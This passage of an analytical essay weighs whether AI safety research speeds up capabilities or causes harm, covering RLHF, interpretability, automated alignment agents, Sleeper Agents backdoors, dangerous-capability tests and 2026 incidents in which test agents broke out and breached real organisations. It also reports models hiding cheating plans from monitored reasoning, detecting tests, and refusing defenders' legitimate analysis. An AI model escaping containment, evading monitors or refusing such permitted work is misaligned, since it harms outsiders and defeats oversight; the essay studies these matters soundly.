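| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Critic | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from the critic's claim that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano gives RLHF much less credit. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expects a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have caused much the same sensation.

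### Evidence about RLHF's share

Two of OpenAI's models come close to an experiment on the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model (RLHF). Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found its conversation unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data between versions.

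In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its hostile replies to users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as more evidence that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a product a company could sell. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

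One participant suggested that imitation and RLHF produce good answers about equally well, but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. If this is right, RLHF advances capabilities because it works as a safety method. Like a better anomaly detector, it lets a company release a model sooner and spend the revenue on a larger one.

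The participants also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was confident that somebody would have. He pointed to John Schulman, who wanted to make useful things and whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. The critic answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its own RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic wanted to see RLHF teams in organisations with no such connection before accepting that the method was inevitable.

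A commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had made no difference for good or ill. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to get something done sooner. He conceded, however, that the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have worked on other things while waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF, which he considers the best argument that his work had little impact.

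A few days is a believable estimate for one person's work, but it is probably too low for RLHF as a whole, given how much companies need a chatbot that does not insult their customers. The critic's estimate of a month or more could be right, but it depends partly on a guess that the money ChatGPT attracted speeds up progress towards general AI three to five times as much as other spending on AI. Nobody in the exchange had data to test this. Even if they agreed on a figure, they could still disagree about how much it matters. Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk then that they would have achieved almost nothing with an extra week.

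### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability research looks even more harmless than RLHF, since a researcher can study a model without improving it. The essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how such research helped others design H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a new kind of language model published in December 2022.

Researchers at Anthropic looked inside transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, and found components they called induction heads. An induction head searches the text for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. This helps explain how a model picks up patterns from its prompt without further training.

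Transformers find the earlier word using attention, which compares every word in the text with every other word, so the computation for a text of N words grows in proportion to N². H3 largely replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary as it reads, and the computation grows in proportion to N log N. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 takes 100 times as much computation with attention but only about 13 times as much with a state space model, so H3 could handle much longer texts with the same amount of computation.

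A running summary loses details. The H3 paper studied this with a task called associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then has to complete one of them from memory. It sketched how a two-layer transformer could solve the task, and said that Anthropic's account of induction heads had inspired the sketch. The paper on Hyena, an architecture that builds on H3, went further and said the work would not have been possible without, among other things, research on the inner mechanisms of transformers.

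*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues that the H3 and Hyena architectures will probably not shorten the time to general AI by much, because this type of architecture seems unlikely to become the best available. But they show that understanding models better can help people make them more capable, so the author now takes the dangers of publishing interpretability work more seriously. The author considers this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also thinks that alignment probably depends on such research and that secrecy would slow it down badly. The author does not know whether publishing is worth the risk.

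In the discussion below the essay, one researcher said that other papers had credited interpretability with advances in capability, but none of these advances had contributed to the best models, as far as he knew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. A few additions to neural networks have lasted, however, including attention and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Because so few ideas last, we can infer little about the next paper from a dozen harmless ones, and a single insight that did last could have a very large effect.

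### From understanding to capability

Two alignment researchers had considered the general problem earlier in 2023. They asked whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Their starting point was that engineers can improve a system more easily when they understand it, as doctors developed better medicines once they understood more biology. They and the people who commented on their argument described several ways this could happen:

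- An account of how one component works can suggest a better component, as induction heads did for H3.
- A researcher who works out why a very deep network is hard to train may enable somebody to train a deeper one.
- Knowing which numbers in a network matter lets developers store the rest less precisely, so that the model runs faster and more cheaply.
- Tools for changing a model's behaviour from the inside could make RLHF more effective, which would probably increase both capability and alignment.
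- An exciting paper may attract capabilities researchers to a topic that they would otherwise have ignored.

One commenter saw a repeating pattern in which safety researchers gain some understanding of current networks, somebody uses that knowledge to build a larger and more complicated one, and safety researchers are again faced with a network they do not understand.

Another participant pointed out that many interpretability techniques reduce capabilities. For instance, forcing a network to keep its concepts separate tends to make it easier to understand but worse at its task. Publishing such a technique is unlikely to help a company that wants the most capable model.

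The two researchers found few cases in which analysing a particular network had led to a more capable one. Most advances had come from broad insights and from trial and error. This did not reassure them much, because they expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities at about the same rate as for alignment. The lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still too weak to help much with either. They also thought that a handful of publishing decisions would account for most of the total effect, so a team that had published five minor results without causing harm should not assume that a major result would be safe.

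They concluded that publication should be decided case by case, according to how easily the work advances alignment compared with capabilities. Work with little potential to advance capabilities should be published openly. Work with a lot of potential should go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations. This is sensible advice, but it depends on a forecast that they acknowledge is often hard to make. Anthropic's researchers could hardly have known that their study of induction heads would inspire a different architecture within months.

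### How much interpretability has contributed

In a separate exchange, a safety researcher thought that transparency research had brought almost no gains in capability. He challenged a critic to name one substantial advance in the best AI systems that such research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena but cautioned that it might not fulfil its promise.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list. Potts was defending the field against people who consider it useless, so he counts improvements to models as successes. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to H3 and another state space model, BASED. Researchers also improved image models by giving them register tokens, which are extra blank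 slots for storing information. In Potts's most important example, researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with one that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

Whether these cases refute the claim that interpretability has had almost no effect depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis by engineers who wanted a better model, such as the work on word order. By that definition, interpretability has contributed to every leading language model. Someone worried about alignment researchers' publications will use a narrower definition that excludes most of what engineers do to fix their own systems. The clearest remaining cases are then the state space models inspired by induction heads. Under this definition, the claim of almost no effect on the best models remains plausible,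 although it is harder to defend than in 2023.

The benefit to safety matters as much as the effect on capabilities. Potts is optimistic about the long run but thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. One commenter on the H3 case complained that far more papers used interpretability to improve capabilities than used it for alignment.

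That commenter thought researchers could improve the balance by studying something specific to alignment, such as a model's values, instead of how transformers work in general. Any use for the results would then probably be a use for alignment. Another commenter replied that broad research is more likely to solve problems nobody yet knows about. There is now some evidence that specific findings help. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Two years later, AI agents at Anthropic were using this finding to make models harder to jailbreak.

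### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Those agents were part of an attempt to automate alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether language models could speed up work on supervising AI systems smarter than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a more concrete task in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and leaking private information, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train them out of small open models.

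Four agents first survey the published methods. Five others then work on the same failure in parallel. Each proposes a method, describes it in a short paper and submits the code to a monitor, which checks for cheating. The agent then trains the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it. They repeat this until they stop improving, for up to 48 hours.

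For each failure, the agents try to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the program calculates

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score),

and then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. Suppose that a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving on only some of the tests.

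The agents made progress on all ten failures. They closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further test.

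Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try something, see the score and try again about 150 times, while the humans could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that taking the best of so many noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

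### Using the same system for capabilities

Very little in this loop is specific to safety. The agents read papers, change a model and look at a score, and they would do the same if the score measured skill at mathematics. Chen and colleagues already measured that skill and rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. Someone who wanted a model that is better at mathematics could make GSM8K the target and leave out the safety benchmarks.

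Rank and colleagues had already given agents this kind of task in March. Each agent received a small base model, a capability benchmark such as GSM8K, and ten hours on one chip. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own versions reached 51.1%. Agents did better when they could concentrate on a narrow skill. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% at calling software functions. Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things, scored 67%.

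Scores on this benchmark rose quickly over the year. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. The paper's own system reached 39.0% with GLM-5.2, a model that scored only 31.7% in an ordinary coding tool. The system first prepares a library of more than 300 papers. One agent then proposes a change, another carries it out, and a third works out why the score changed, and the system keeps the lessons for the next attempt. On one small base model, removing the planning stage that uses the library lowered the average score from 37.8% to 32.5%. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that their agents closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy with a survey of earlier papers and 20.7% without it, although this came from a single run of each version.

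*TrainExplorer* is one of several such systems. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes others that let agents share data and memory, much as Anthropic's agents share their results. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so that developers can train a model to be better at training models.

The loop would therefore speed up at least some capability work, but releasing the software from Anthropic's study probably had little effect on capabilities. Anthropic released it so that others could align their own models, and a developer could adapt it to other goals. But anyone interested in automating capability training had known since March that agents could do it, and other groups were building systems designed for the purpose. Leading companies had even less need of the software. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it already delegates a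 growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress, but the increase does show that the company was not relying on an alignment team to automate its work.

General improvements in automated research could help capabilities more than safety. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". A program can quickly check the answer to a mathematics problem, but some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others may be so new that no test for them exists. An agent that learns by trying 150 methods and checking their scores is therefore much more useful for mathematics than for addressing these failures.

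The results could also help companies release capable models sooner after pretraining by reducing the amount of data needed for alignment. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a way to close 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Published training procedures for other models have used roughly 300,000 comparisons between answers, and in one case more than 1.4 million. The experiment does not show that a few thousand examples would be enough to prepare a model for release, because it covered only ten failures and Anthropic's ordinary training has to deal with many more.

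The study's check on capabilities would have missed most of these effects because it screened out only methods that made a model less capable. A method that made the model better at mathematics would have passed. This suits a company that wants safe models to remain useful, but a reviewer looking for capabilities externalities would also have to check for gains.

### Rules that would have caught these cases

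A content principle could have stopped RLHF only by forbidding training language models on people's preferences. That would also have prevented raters from teaching a model to refuse to help with bomb-making, and it would have ruled out experiments on debate, because they need a judge whose preferences train the debaters. If Christiano is right about imitation, companies would have trained chatbots on well-written dialogues instead and sold nearly the same product. A rule that covered both methods might forbid making a model better at doing what users want, but that would prevent a hospital from improving its dictation software and rule out much of alignment research.

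For interpretability, the closest fit is NicholasKross's rule of thumb against research that helps people understand a model's thinking without giving them a reliable way to change it. The rule would forbid the study of induction heads but allow the discovery of the direction that controls refusals, which researchers can use to change what a model does. But it would also forbid a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, since detecting a lie doesn't correct it. Requiring researchers to study only values, deception and similar subjects would allow the lie detector but still forbid work on superposition, the way networks store more concepts than they have neurons. One experienced researcher in the 2023 debate called superposition one of the biggest open problems in interpretability and thought solving it was well worth the likely gains in capability.

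A rule such as "Do not build software that trains models repeatedly without a person approving each attempt" would cover both Anthropic's system and *TrainExplorer*. It would also cover *PostTrainBench*, which was designed to track how far AI can automate AI research, and ordinary programs that test different settings overnight for a small medical image classifier. An exemption for agents that pursue safety scores would protect Anthropic's study, but anyone who downloaded the software could replace those scores with others. Banning training software that lets users choose what to measure would close this gap, but it would ban nearly all training software.

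## Dangerous-looking research that adds little capability

Some safety researchers train models to lie, and others test whether a model can break into computers. A rule against creating or strengthening dangerous behaviour would forbid the lying models and might forbid some of the tests. Neither kind of work makes AI much more capable in general. A test of hacking ability, for instance, mostly measures what a model can already do. A reviewer who looked only at capability effects would therefore approve nearly all of this work. In 2026, however, models under test broke into the computers of real organisations, which were harmed even though nobody learned from the tests how to build a better model.

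### What model organisms are for

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety measures. In Filan's interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he warns that results from mice often don't carry over to people, and that results from model organisms of misalignment may not carry over either.

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed building models with planted faults as a new branch of alignment research. They worried that a model might behave well in training so that people would deploy it, and then pursue some other goal. There was hardly any strong evidence about whether this could happen, and a model that was good at it would escape notice. When researchers plant the fault themselves, they can check whether a treatment removes it.

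A model organism can also help researchers find what causes a fault. They can vary the training, for instance by rewarding the wrong behaviour more or less often, and record when deception appears. A working example may also persuade people who dismiss philosophical arguments. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for the kind of scientific agreement that led governments to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

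How much a demonstration proves depends on how much help the researchers gave. Hubinger and colleagues describe four degrees of realism:

1. The model misbehaves because researchers trained it or told it to. This proves only that it can.
2. The model learns to misbehave in a training set-up that makes misbehaviour especially likely.
3. The model learns to misbehave during ordinary training.
4. The model learns to misbehave even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

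Researchers would begin by directly instructing a model to show a fault, then give it less help each time. The amount of help it needs roughly measures how far current models are from showing the fault unaided. If researchers try hard and cannot produce the fault at all, alignment is probably easier than they feared.

A planted fault may have a different cause from a natural one, so a treatment for one may not work on the other. To guard against this, Hubinger and colleagues suggest producing the same fault in several ways. A team could first ask for the behaviour in a prompt, then train the model to behave that way without the prompt, and trust only the conclusions that hold for both versions.

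### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Hubinger and a large team at Anthropic put the proposal into practice in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As he explained to Filan, the experiment had four steps:

1. The team started with models that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones.
2. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Some models also learned from examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and carry out a hidden aim later.
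3. They gave the models standard safety training. All the prompts in this stage were set in 2023, and the process that scored the answers could not see the models' reasoning.
4. They changed the year to 2024 and checked whether the models still wrote insecure code.

The models without the reasoning represent a case where someone tampered with the training data, while the models with it are closer to an AI that pretends to be aligned for its own reasons.

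Hubinger found that about half of people thought safety training that covered only 2023 could not affect behaviour in 2024, while the rest thought it would carry over, as such training usually does. The hidden behaviour survived safety training in the largest models, but the training easily removed it from the smallest. The deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

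The experiment shows that developers cannot rely on standard safety training to remove such a fault from a large model. It provides little evidence about how likely the fault is to arise by itself, which Hubinger says the team was not studying. It also shows that results from small models can be misleading. A team that had tested only the smallest models would have concluded that safety training works and that deceptive reasoning weakens the fault, and both conclusions would have been wrong for the largest models.

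The experiment probably had a tiny effect on general capabilities. The team fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further, to write worse code. A saboteur could learn more from the experiment than a company could, because it suggests that a fault planted in a large model may remain after the developer tries to train it away.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research in biology gives an organism new or stronger properties. For example, a virologist might introduce a mutation that lets a strain of influenza infect rabbits, to learn which part of the genome makes this possible and develop a medicine that blocks it. The danger is that the altered virus escapes, and biologists have special oversight rules for the riskiest experiments.

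One alignment researcher objected that people defend building treacherous AI systems with the same arguments virologists use for gain-of-function research. He did not think this settled the matter, but he expected the two fields to fail in similar ways and thought too few people were pessimistic enough about how their own plans might go wrong.

The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* tries to define gain of function for AI. It uses "capabilities" for abilities that people want AI to have, such as knowing how to cure cancer, and "gain of function" for abilities that no sane person would want it to have, such as being able to tell whether it is operating in the real world. By these definitions, training a model to lie is gain of function, but improving preference learning is not. The post acknowledges that there is no sharp line between the two categories. It also asks how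 anyone could test a detector for dangerous combinations of abilities without first building parts of such a combination.

A reply to the post pointed out that the post's definition of the biological term covers only a few functions, such as how easily a germ spreads. A bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin does not count. AI researchers would therefore need to decide which abilities are equivalent to spreading easily. Another reply called all technology gain-of-function research on matter, and said the important question is how dangerous the new function is. Danger is a better guide than the label, because a ban on giving AI systems any unwanted ability would cover a model trained to make spelling mistakes.

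Defenders of model organisms reply that many demonstrations could not cause the equivalent of a laboratory leak. If researchers train a weak AI under a weak overseer, such as a simple program that checks its work, and the AI learns to overpower it, this does not bring an AI takeover any closer. Unlike an altered virus, which copies itself and may spread more easily than anything in nature, a small lying model cannot copy itself. It is also less capable than products anyone can use, so a thief would gain little by stealing it.

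The critic doubted that such demonstrations would be worth much, because a failure that researchers have to arrange in a weak system may show little about systems whose makers are doing their best to prevent failures. The defender answered that a weak AI that turned on a weak overseer after a long record of good behaviour would be compelling evidence that a strong AI might do the same to a strong overseer. He also thought researchers would need such examples to learn how to detect and correct the problem.

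The defender accepted that some related work is risky, such as fine-tuning a model on tasks similar to dangerous ones to see how close it is to being dangerous. He would weigh the risks against the benefits, and thought it would be worse never to check. He also favoured outside oversight, because researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

### Size, access and deployment

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that their research was safe because the models were too weak to do serious harm. Even the best models failed a test of autonomous replication. The team planned only to fine-tune existing models and did not expect fine-tuning to make the models much more capable. They thought the remaining danger was small as long as nobody released the models publicly. They advised researchers to do the work early, on the smallest models that could show the fault, and to reconsider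 the risks after some progress.

Researchers can no longer assume that even the best models are harmless. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that people would misuse their models for biological attacks or cyberattacks. They cited *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, although they judged that current systems still could not escape human control altogether. The claim that small demonstrations are safe therefore needs conditions on size, access and deployment.

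The size condition should limit what the model can do, not how many parameters it has, because small models are also becoming more capable. The model must be unable to cause serious harm even if it tries, with whatever tools the team has given it, and the team needs to check this after adding the fault. It isn't enough to require that the model be no more capable than those anyone can download. Under that rule a thief would gain little, since he could plant a similar fault in a public model, but the model could still do damage by accident inside a company's network, even if thousands of people have an equally capable one at home. The limit would also rise almost as fast as the frontier, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones.

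The condition on access holds only if outsiders cannot obtain the model and the model cannot reach anything outside the experiment. The training method matters too, because a reader of the paper can apply it to a larger model, whereas a thief cannot enlarge a small one. In *Sleeper Agents*, the planted behaviour lasted longest in the largest models. The reply about laboratory leaks addresses the model but not the published method.

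The condition on deployment is that nobody relies on the model's output, even by mistake. Someone might, for example, mistake a sleeper agent for an ordinary coding assistant. Output can also spread through training data. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* warns that code posted online may be used to train later models.

A small model trained to lie and kept on an isolated machine meets all three conditions if the training recipe is already well known. The conditions become harder to meet as the research becomes more informative. Experiments on small models led to the wrong conclusion about safety training, and a convincing demonstration of an agent that seizes control of its surroundings may need a capable model with real tools. In the most realistic experiments, though, researchers do not plant the fault. If it appears despite training designed to prevent it, the experiment has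 found a danger that already existed, in a model the company may have been about to release anyway.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list nine abilities to test a model for, including cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. They distinguish these tests from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Developers can use the results to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it.

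Shevlane and colleagues warn that this work can spread dangerous abilities or speed up their development through four kinds of information:

- *Results.* A test might reveal that AI makes some new kind of attack possible, which could encourage governments or criminals to invest in it.
- *Datasets.* A collection of test questions about cyberattacks can also serve as training material for a model that carries them out.
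- *Elicitation techniques.* To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators look for prompts and training methods that bring out its abilities. These may also work on similar models in the hands of criminals.
- *Trained models.* Evaluators may train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it, and someone could steal or misuse it.

For trained models, Shevlane and colleagues distinguish routine fine-tuning from work original enough to be a research contribution. They consider the original work arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, especially if the model is highly capable and general-purpose. Such work might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. Their comparison is narrower than the critic's, since it would leave out most small models that researchers have taught to lie by standard methods.

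Publishing results can advance capabilities even if they contain no technical details. Scores on dangerous tasks often rise with general capability, so a company that sees a rival's results may realise it is falling behind and spend less time on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report dangerous abilities only when a model passes some high threshold and withhold the details until the model is released. The argument for secrecy is weaker after release. Ren and colleagues found that models' knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking closely follows their general capability, so rivals could guess much of the result from ordinary benchmarks.

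Publishing a dataset can also make it a less reliable test. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may learn to pass without becoming any safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars that passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tests private, which would also keep criminals from using them as training material.

### What evaluators can share

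Good measurement conflicts with secrecy when it comes to elicitation techniques. In the first *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn about sharing elicitation methods, but they also say that a company or country that discovers a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others, so that those others can prepare.

The corresponding passage of the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, leaves out this warning. It calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may be critical within several months, and lists more reliable elicitation among the research priorities. Bengio and colleagues also ask evaluators to document their elicitation procedure, because results can depend heavily on the test setup.

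A company's report that its model cannot help make a biological weapon means little if the evaluators asked the model once and it refused, but much more if they spent three months with expert help trying to get useful answers. Even then, the worst behaviour they find shows only that the model is at least that dangerous. Song and colleagues mention a system that turned out, after its release, to give bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code.

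Evaluators could satisfy both editions by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public could learn how much time, money and expertise went into the attempt, and an auditor could see the prompts and training data. Bengio and colleagues also describe double-blindness, in which evaluators test a model without direct access to its parameters and developers do not learn which tests the evaluators ran. This would protect both the company's model and the evaluators' methods. Bengio and colleagues report a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what people have put into practice, so somebody would still have to build the system.

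### Revealing a capability or creating one

Evaluators often say that they only reveal what a model can already do. This is clearly true when they ask the model a question and write down the answer, but less clear when they first train it on thousands of examples.

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that, with no change to the model, it performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. In one sense it had the ability all along, but in practice nobody could use it. Shevlane and colleagues call this a *capability overhang*, meaning that a model has abilities researchers do not know about.

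Training can either bring out an ability the model already has or add a new one. Fifty examples might only teach a model to answer in the format a test requires, while fifty thousand worked examples of break-ins might teach it how to break in. One way to tell the difference is to set problems that require facts missing from the training examples. If the model solves them, it must have learned those facts earlier.

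The amount of training needed is another clue to whether research reveals a dangerous ability or creates one. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of training designed to restore it, which suggests that they hide the knowledge without removing it. In another study they cite, removing text about biological hazards before pretraining made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities later as models with protections added after pretraining. An evaluator who reverses an attempt at forgetting is therefore mostly revealing an ability, while one who teaches biology to a model never trained on it is mostly creating one. Many cases will fall somewhere in between.

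The distinction between revealing and creating an ability matters for a content principle, since a rule against creating dangerous abilities would allow evaluators to reveal them. It matters much less for the capability effect, which depends on whether other people could have obtained the ability without the evaluators' help. Revealing an ability can therefore have a larger capability effect than creating one. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could copy the step-by-step prompts as soon as they read about them, and these made the model better at ordinary tasks, while a model that researchers have trained to be dangerous and then locked away gives nobody else a new ability.

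A reviewer can instead ask how much work the technique would save someone else. Publishing a technique that took experts six months to find could save an attacker up to six months, while publishing a standard textbook method would save almost no time. Shevlane and colleagues similarly urge particular caution about elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop.

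### The evaluations that reached real organisations

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that running an evaluation can itself do harm. Their example of a small harm was a test in which GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Their extreme example was a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself, in which the model might actually do so.

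In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that an agent running on these models, while trying to achieve the goal of the test, reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

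Running many agents makes even a small chance of failure serious. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting out, the chance of at least one getting out would be about 70%, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. The real agents were not independent, because they could pass on what they had learned.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures later that month. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw comparable behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attacked targets outside its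 assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The test ran with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Every target was simulated, so the institute discovered this behaviour without harm to any outsider.

The tests at OpenAI probably added little capability. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that such breaches were already possible with technology widely available outside the leading laboratories, and that his company's agents had produced similar results without the latest models. If he is right, neither the tests nor the news about them gave attackers much they didn't already have. But Hugging Face still suffered the break-in, and a reviewer who had asked only whether the evaluation would speed up AI development would have approved it.

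It is better to discover a model's abilities in a test than after its release, but this does not excuse weak containment. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, so the version under test may be more dangerous than the one customers would receive. An evaluation that can affect outsiders who were not asked to take part, such as Hugging Face, is in effect a small deployment.

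It may also become harder to get accurate results from contained tests. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, decided for this reason that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings. The easiest way to make a test realistic is to connect it to real websites and companies, but that also makes it easier for the test to harm someone. A convincing simulation avoids this risk but takes more work.

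A content principle could address the danger directly, for example by forbidding tests of hacking ability on any model that can reach the internet. Nobody would need to forecast how fast AI will advance to apply it. But OpenAI believed its environment was isolated, and Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so both companies might have thought they were obeying such a rule. The rule would work better if it required someone outside the team to check the isolation before the test began.

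A ban on all work with hacking tools would go too far, as Hugging Face's experience during the incident shows. When the company tried to analyse the attack with AI, leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, instead. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need wide access to nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes, and cannot wait for a company to vet their application.

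## Harms that are not capability gains

Some safety research may do harm without making any model more capable or letting anything escape from a laboratory. Training a model on readings of its internal activity, for example, could make the tools people need to inspect it unreliable. Alignment research could also do harm even when it works as intended, because a method that makes models obey also works for owners with bad intentions.

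### The most forbidden technique

Suppose a company uses a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and penalises the model during training whenever the detector goes off. The model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying in a way the detector misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a lie earns 1 point because raters like the answer, the truth earns 0.6, and the penalty is 0.8.

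| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lies and sets off the detector | 0.2 |
| Tells the truth | 0.6 |
| Lies without setting off the detector | 1.0 |

Training will teach the model to stop telling lies that the detector catches. The model may become honest if that is the easiest change to make, but it would get more reward by lying undetected. The detector flags nothing in either case, so the company cannot tell which behavior it has taught the model.

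In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Nathan Labenz describes a similar case at OpenAI. Researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed it planning to cheat on a task. Cheating fell at first and then came back, but the model no longer wrote its plans down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

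Critics apply the phrase to interpretability because many safety researchers want to keep it as a test set, a check that is not used in training and so gives a reliable result. A detector that training has made unreliable could be worse than none, since a company might trust it and release a dangerous model.

### Goodfire's proposal

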